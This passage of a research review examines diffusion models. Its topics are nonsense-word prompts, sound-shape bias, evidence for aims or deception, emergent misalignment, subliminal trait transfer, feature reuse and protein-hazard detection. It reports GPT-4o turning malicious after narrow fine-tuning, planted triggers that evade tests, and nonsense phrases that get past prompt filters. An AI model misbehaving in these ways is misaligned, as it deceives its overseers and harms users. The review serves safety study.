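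The way the text encoder splits words into tokens probably explains part of this. It breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments that also occur in familiar ones. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* points out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family. If the two words share a fragment that is rare elsewhere, the vectors for the invented word may be close to those for birds. Daras and Dimakis also suspected that their phrase's vector was close to the one for "bird", but they couldn't inspect the vectors to check.

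A generator also can't reject a meaningless prompt, so it always draws something, and people are more likely to share the results that seem meaningful. According to The Conversation, none of these explanations is complete, since removing single letters from the invented words changed the pictures in quite specific ways.

DALL-E 2 isn't a version of Stable Diffusion, but Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, found a milder effect of invented words in Stable Diffusion. People tend to match the word "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones. The researchers made up 324 words from letters with "sharp" sounds, such as "kitaki", and 324 from letters with "round" sounds, such as "bodubo". They put each word into the prompt "a 3D rendering of a ... shaped object" and scored the pictures with CLIP:

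$$\gamma_w = \hat{v}_w \cdot \hat{a}$$

Here $\hat{v}_w$ is the average embedding of the pictures for word $w$, and $\hat{a}$ is the direction from ten adjectives such as "round" and "plump" to ten such as "spiky" and "jagged". Both have length 1. A higher score means sharper-looking pictures, and the scores distinguished the two groups of words with an AUROC of 0.74.

The team also asked people to match pairs of pictures with pairs of words, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a CLIP model and CLIP might therefore have had the same bias as the generator. People were right 73 per cent of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" and 55 per cent for the other invented words, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The letters of a meaningless word therefore influence the picture, but only slightly in most cases. Alper and Averbuch-Elor attribute this to broad correlations between sounds and shapes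 in the training captions, because the kiki-bouba experiment rarely appears in the data.

Invented words can still be a practical problem, because a filter that checks prompts for forbidden words will miss a nonsense phrase that happens to produce the same picture. This gap in the filter can exist even if the generator has no secret language.

### What evidence of an aim would look like

A recurring face or an odd response to a nonsense prompt does not show that Stable Diffusion has an aim. Its original training never measures viewers' reactions, so it wouldn't reward a tendency to influence them. Further training on people's ratings could reward pictures that please the raters, but each picture would still be judged separately. The denoiser only outputs a latent and retains nothing afterwards, so it can't carry out a plan over several runs or check whether a picture affected the world.

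This makes long-term aims very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out steady tendencies across many pictures, such as stereotypes. A model can draw men for nearly every prompt about a CEO without aiming to promote men, so consistency isn't enough to show an aim.

Persistence in the face of interference would be better evidence of something more than image concepts, but some ordinary behaviour looks like it. Erased concepts often return, but in those experiments the researchers or their software searched for an input that brought them back, or someone trained the model further, so the model didn't restore them by itself. When researchers tried to move an object late in a run, it usually stayed where it was. The later steps are trained to complete whatever the latent already shows, so this would happen with any object.

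A convincing experiment would block one kind of content in several unrelated ways, using prompts that ask for something else. The model would have to restore that content without outside help, and more often than it restored other content that had been equally likely to appear. The researchers would then need to find an internal state whose removal stopped the model from restoring the content but left it able to draw the content on request. Without checking that the model could still draw it, they might only have removed the concept.

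Deception would require the model to hide something from the people testing it. The denoiser receives only the prompt, the noisy latent and the timestep, so any sign of a test would have to be in these inputs. Researchers could compare well-known test prompts, such as those in I2P, with unpublished prompts that ask for the same things. If the model made fewer unsafe pictures for the well-known ones, the most likely reason would be that its developers had used those prompts in safety training. A copy with a planted trigger can also pass ordinary tests and misbehave later, but the intent is that of whoever planted the trigger.

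### Misbehaviour that spreads during training

Language models sometimes acquire behaviour that their training data doesn't seem to contain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley et al. trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards it also gave malicious advice and argued that humans should be enslaved, neither of which involved code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

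It's not obvious how to measure misalignment in an image generator. For language models, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, use an automatic judge to score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (being safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes answers that are merely garbled. They also found that open-ended questions produced more misaligned answers than narrow ones. An equivalent test for Stable Diffusion might train it on one narrow kind of harmful picture, such as gore, and then check whether open-ended, harmless prompts also produced hateful or sexual pictures. The test would have to exclude damaged pictures and simple leakage of gore into everything.

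Searches found no example of emergent misalignment in an image generator. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports it in Gemma3-4B, which takes pictures as input but answers in text. After the same harmful training, the model scored about 71 on the paper's measure of misalignment in tests that included pictures and about 41 in text-only tests.

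The closest parallel in image generators is the loss of safety edits after harmless training, which Alam and colleagues attribute to an "unintentional attacker". But the model doesn't seem to acquire anything new. In a small test of version 1.4, *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* found 10 unsafe pictures before a safety edit, 2 after it and 11 after further training, as one would expect if the training had undone the edit. A new and broader tendency to produce harmful pictures should have pushed the count well above 10.

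A second phenomenon, subliminal learning, does have a counterpart in image generation. In language models, a teacher model prompted to favor owls in its answers generates sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers starts to favor owls too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL, a language model that also serves as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. They trained each student on 100,000 examples containing only numbers, then replaced the original text encoder with it and left the denoiser unchanged.

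With students of teachers that loved an animal, Qwen-Image drew that animal more often. The increase ranged from 4.2 to 9.4 percentage points for prompts such as "A predator", which didn't name an animal. Colours and artistic styles increased by less than one point. Whether the teacher loved or hated the animal carried over much less clearly than the animal itself. Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more cats, by 7.8 points on prompts for a loved animal and 15.1 points on prompts for a hated one. For students of a teacher that loved cats, the increases were 16.5 and 25.2 points.

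The team attribute the difference between animals and colours to how training changes the text vectors. Much of the change is the same for every token in the prompt, and this can decide which animal appears when the prompt leaves the choice open. Changing the colour of a dress requires a large change concentrated on the word "dress".

The colours were nevertheless detectable in the weights. To find them, Amjith and colleagues gave every candidate word a score:

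$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat{\tau}_w^{\,T}\, \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W_m$ is the change that training made to weight matrix $m$, and $\hat{\tau}_w$ is the direction that represents the word $w$ in the original model. If a change adds to the output only along $(0, 1)$, with a strength of 2, a word with the direction $(0, 1)$ scores 4 and a word with the direction $(1, 0)$ scores 0. The correct word ranked first among 12,688 English words for 24 of the 30 students with the main animal and colour traits, including 14 of the 15 colour students. The colour students' traits barely showed in their pictures, so an audit of the images would have missed them.

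So a text encoder can have a trait that isn't visible in its training data or in the pictures made with it. The experiment doesn't show that Stable Diffusion's text encoders have such traits. They don't generate text, so nobody could train them on number sequences in quite this way, and developers normally leave them frozen. The method is a greater concern for newer image generators that use a chat model as the text encoder. Amjith and colleagues tested only harmless traits and leave open whether social biases would spread in the same way.

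It's also uncertain which models could pass traits to one another. Earlier work suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes this for language models, reporting that the two don't have to share initial weights, training data, size or architecture.

### Using the features for other tasks

Stable Diffusion's activations can affect people without producing a picture if someone uses them in another system. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram fed photographs into version 1.5 with an empty prompt and trained a small classifier on the resulting activations to identify breeds of cat and dog, types of aircraft and everyday objects. The classifier worked best with activations from a layer in the second half of the U-Net. The narrowest layer held coarser information, such as an object's shape and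 position, which was often enough to tell a sailing ship from an elephant but less useful for telling breeds apart.

Tests on images of pets and aircraft can't show whether such a classifier would treat groups of people differently. This is worth checking because researchers have also found directions for gender, age and race in the narrowest layer. A classifier meant to predict someone's occupation from a photograph could learn to use those directions, especially if its training examples were unbalanced. The altered text encoder that misled users of a search engine is a different case, because a planted trigger caused the problem, rather than ordinary training.

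### Hazards in a model that designs proteins

Researchers can use the same interpretability methods on diffusion models that don't produce images. *VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) studied RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins by removing noise from atom positions. A laboratory can then make the protein, so a hazardous design could lead to a physical toxin.

The team added some noise to the structures of known hazardous and harmless proteins, gave them to the model and recorded its activations while it redesigned the proteins. They passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and trained a simple classifier on the result. At the best of the three layers they tried, the classifier distinguished hazardous from harmless proteins with an AUROC of 0.877 when they split the data at random.

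A random split can be misleading because related proteins often have similar shapes. If one snake toxin is in the training set and a close relative is in the test set, the classifier may only have to recognise the family. Yu and Olson therefore repeated the test with closely related proteins kept on the same side of the split. The AUROC fell to 0.817, ranging from 0.717 to 0.982 across the five test groups. Each group contained only about 55 examples, so the average is uncertain. A classifier using the original activations scored 0.763, but the 0.054 difference is small compared with the variation between groups.

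One feature was active on a few neighbouring positions in a viper neurotoxin, and by itself distinguished the two classes with an AUROC of 0.819. But the model had received the hazardous structure as input, so the activations might only reflect the shape of that input.

The team also tried to show that the model uses this information. They added a "hazard" direction to the activations while the model redesigned ten hazardous proteins, and had a separate classifier rate how dangerous the new designs were. The ratings stayed the same at every strength they tried. Yu and Olson suggest that the model may have run too few denoising steps for the change to take effect, or that the step that converts a structure into a protein sequence cancelled it out. The features can help flag a hazardous protein, but nobody has yet shown that changing them makes a design safer or more dangerous.
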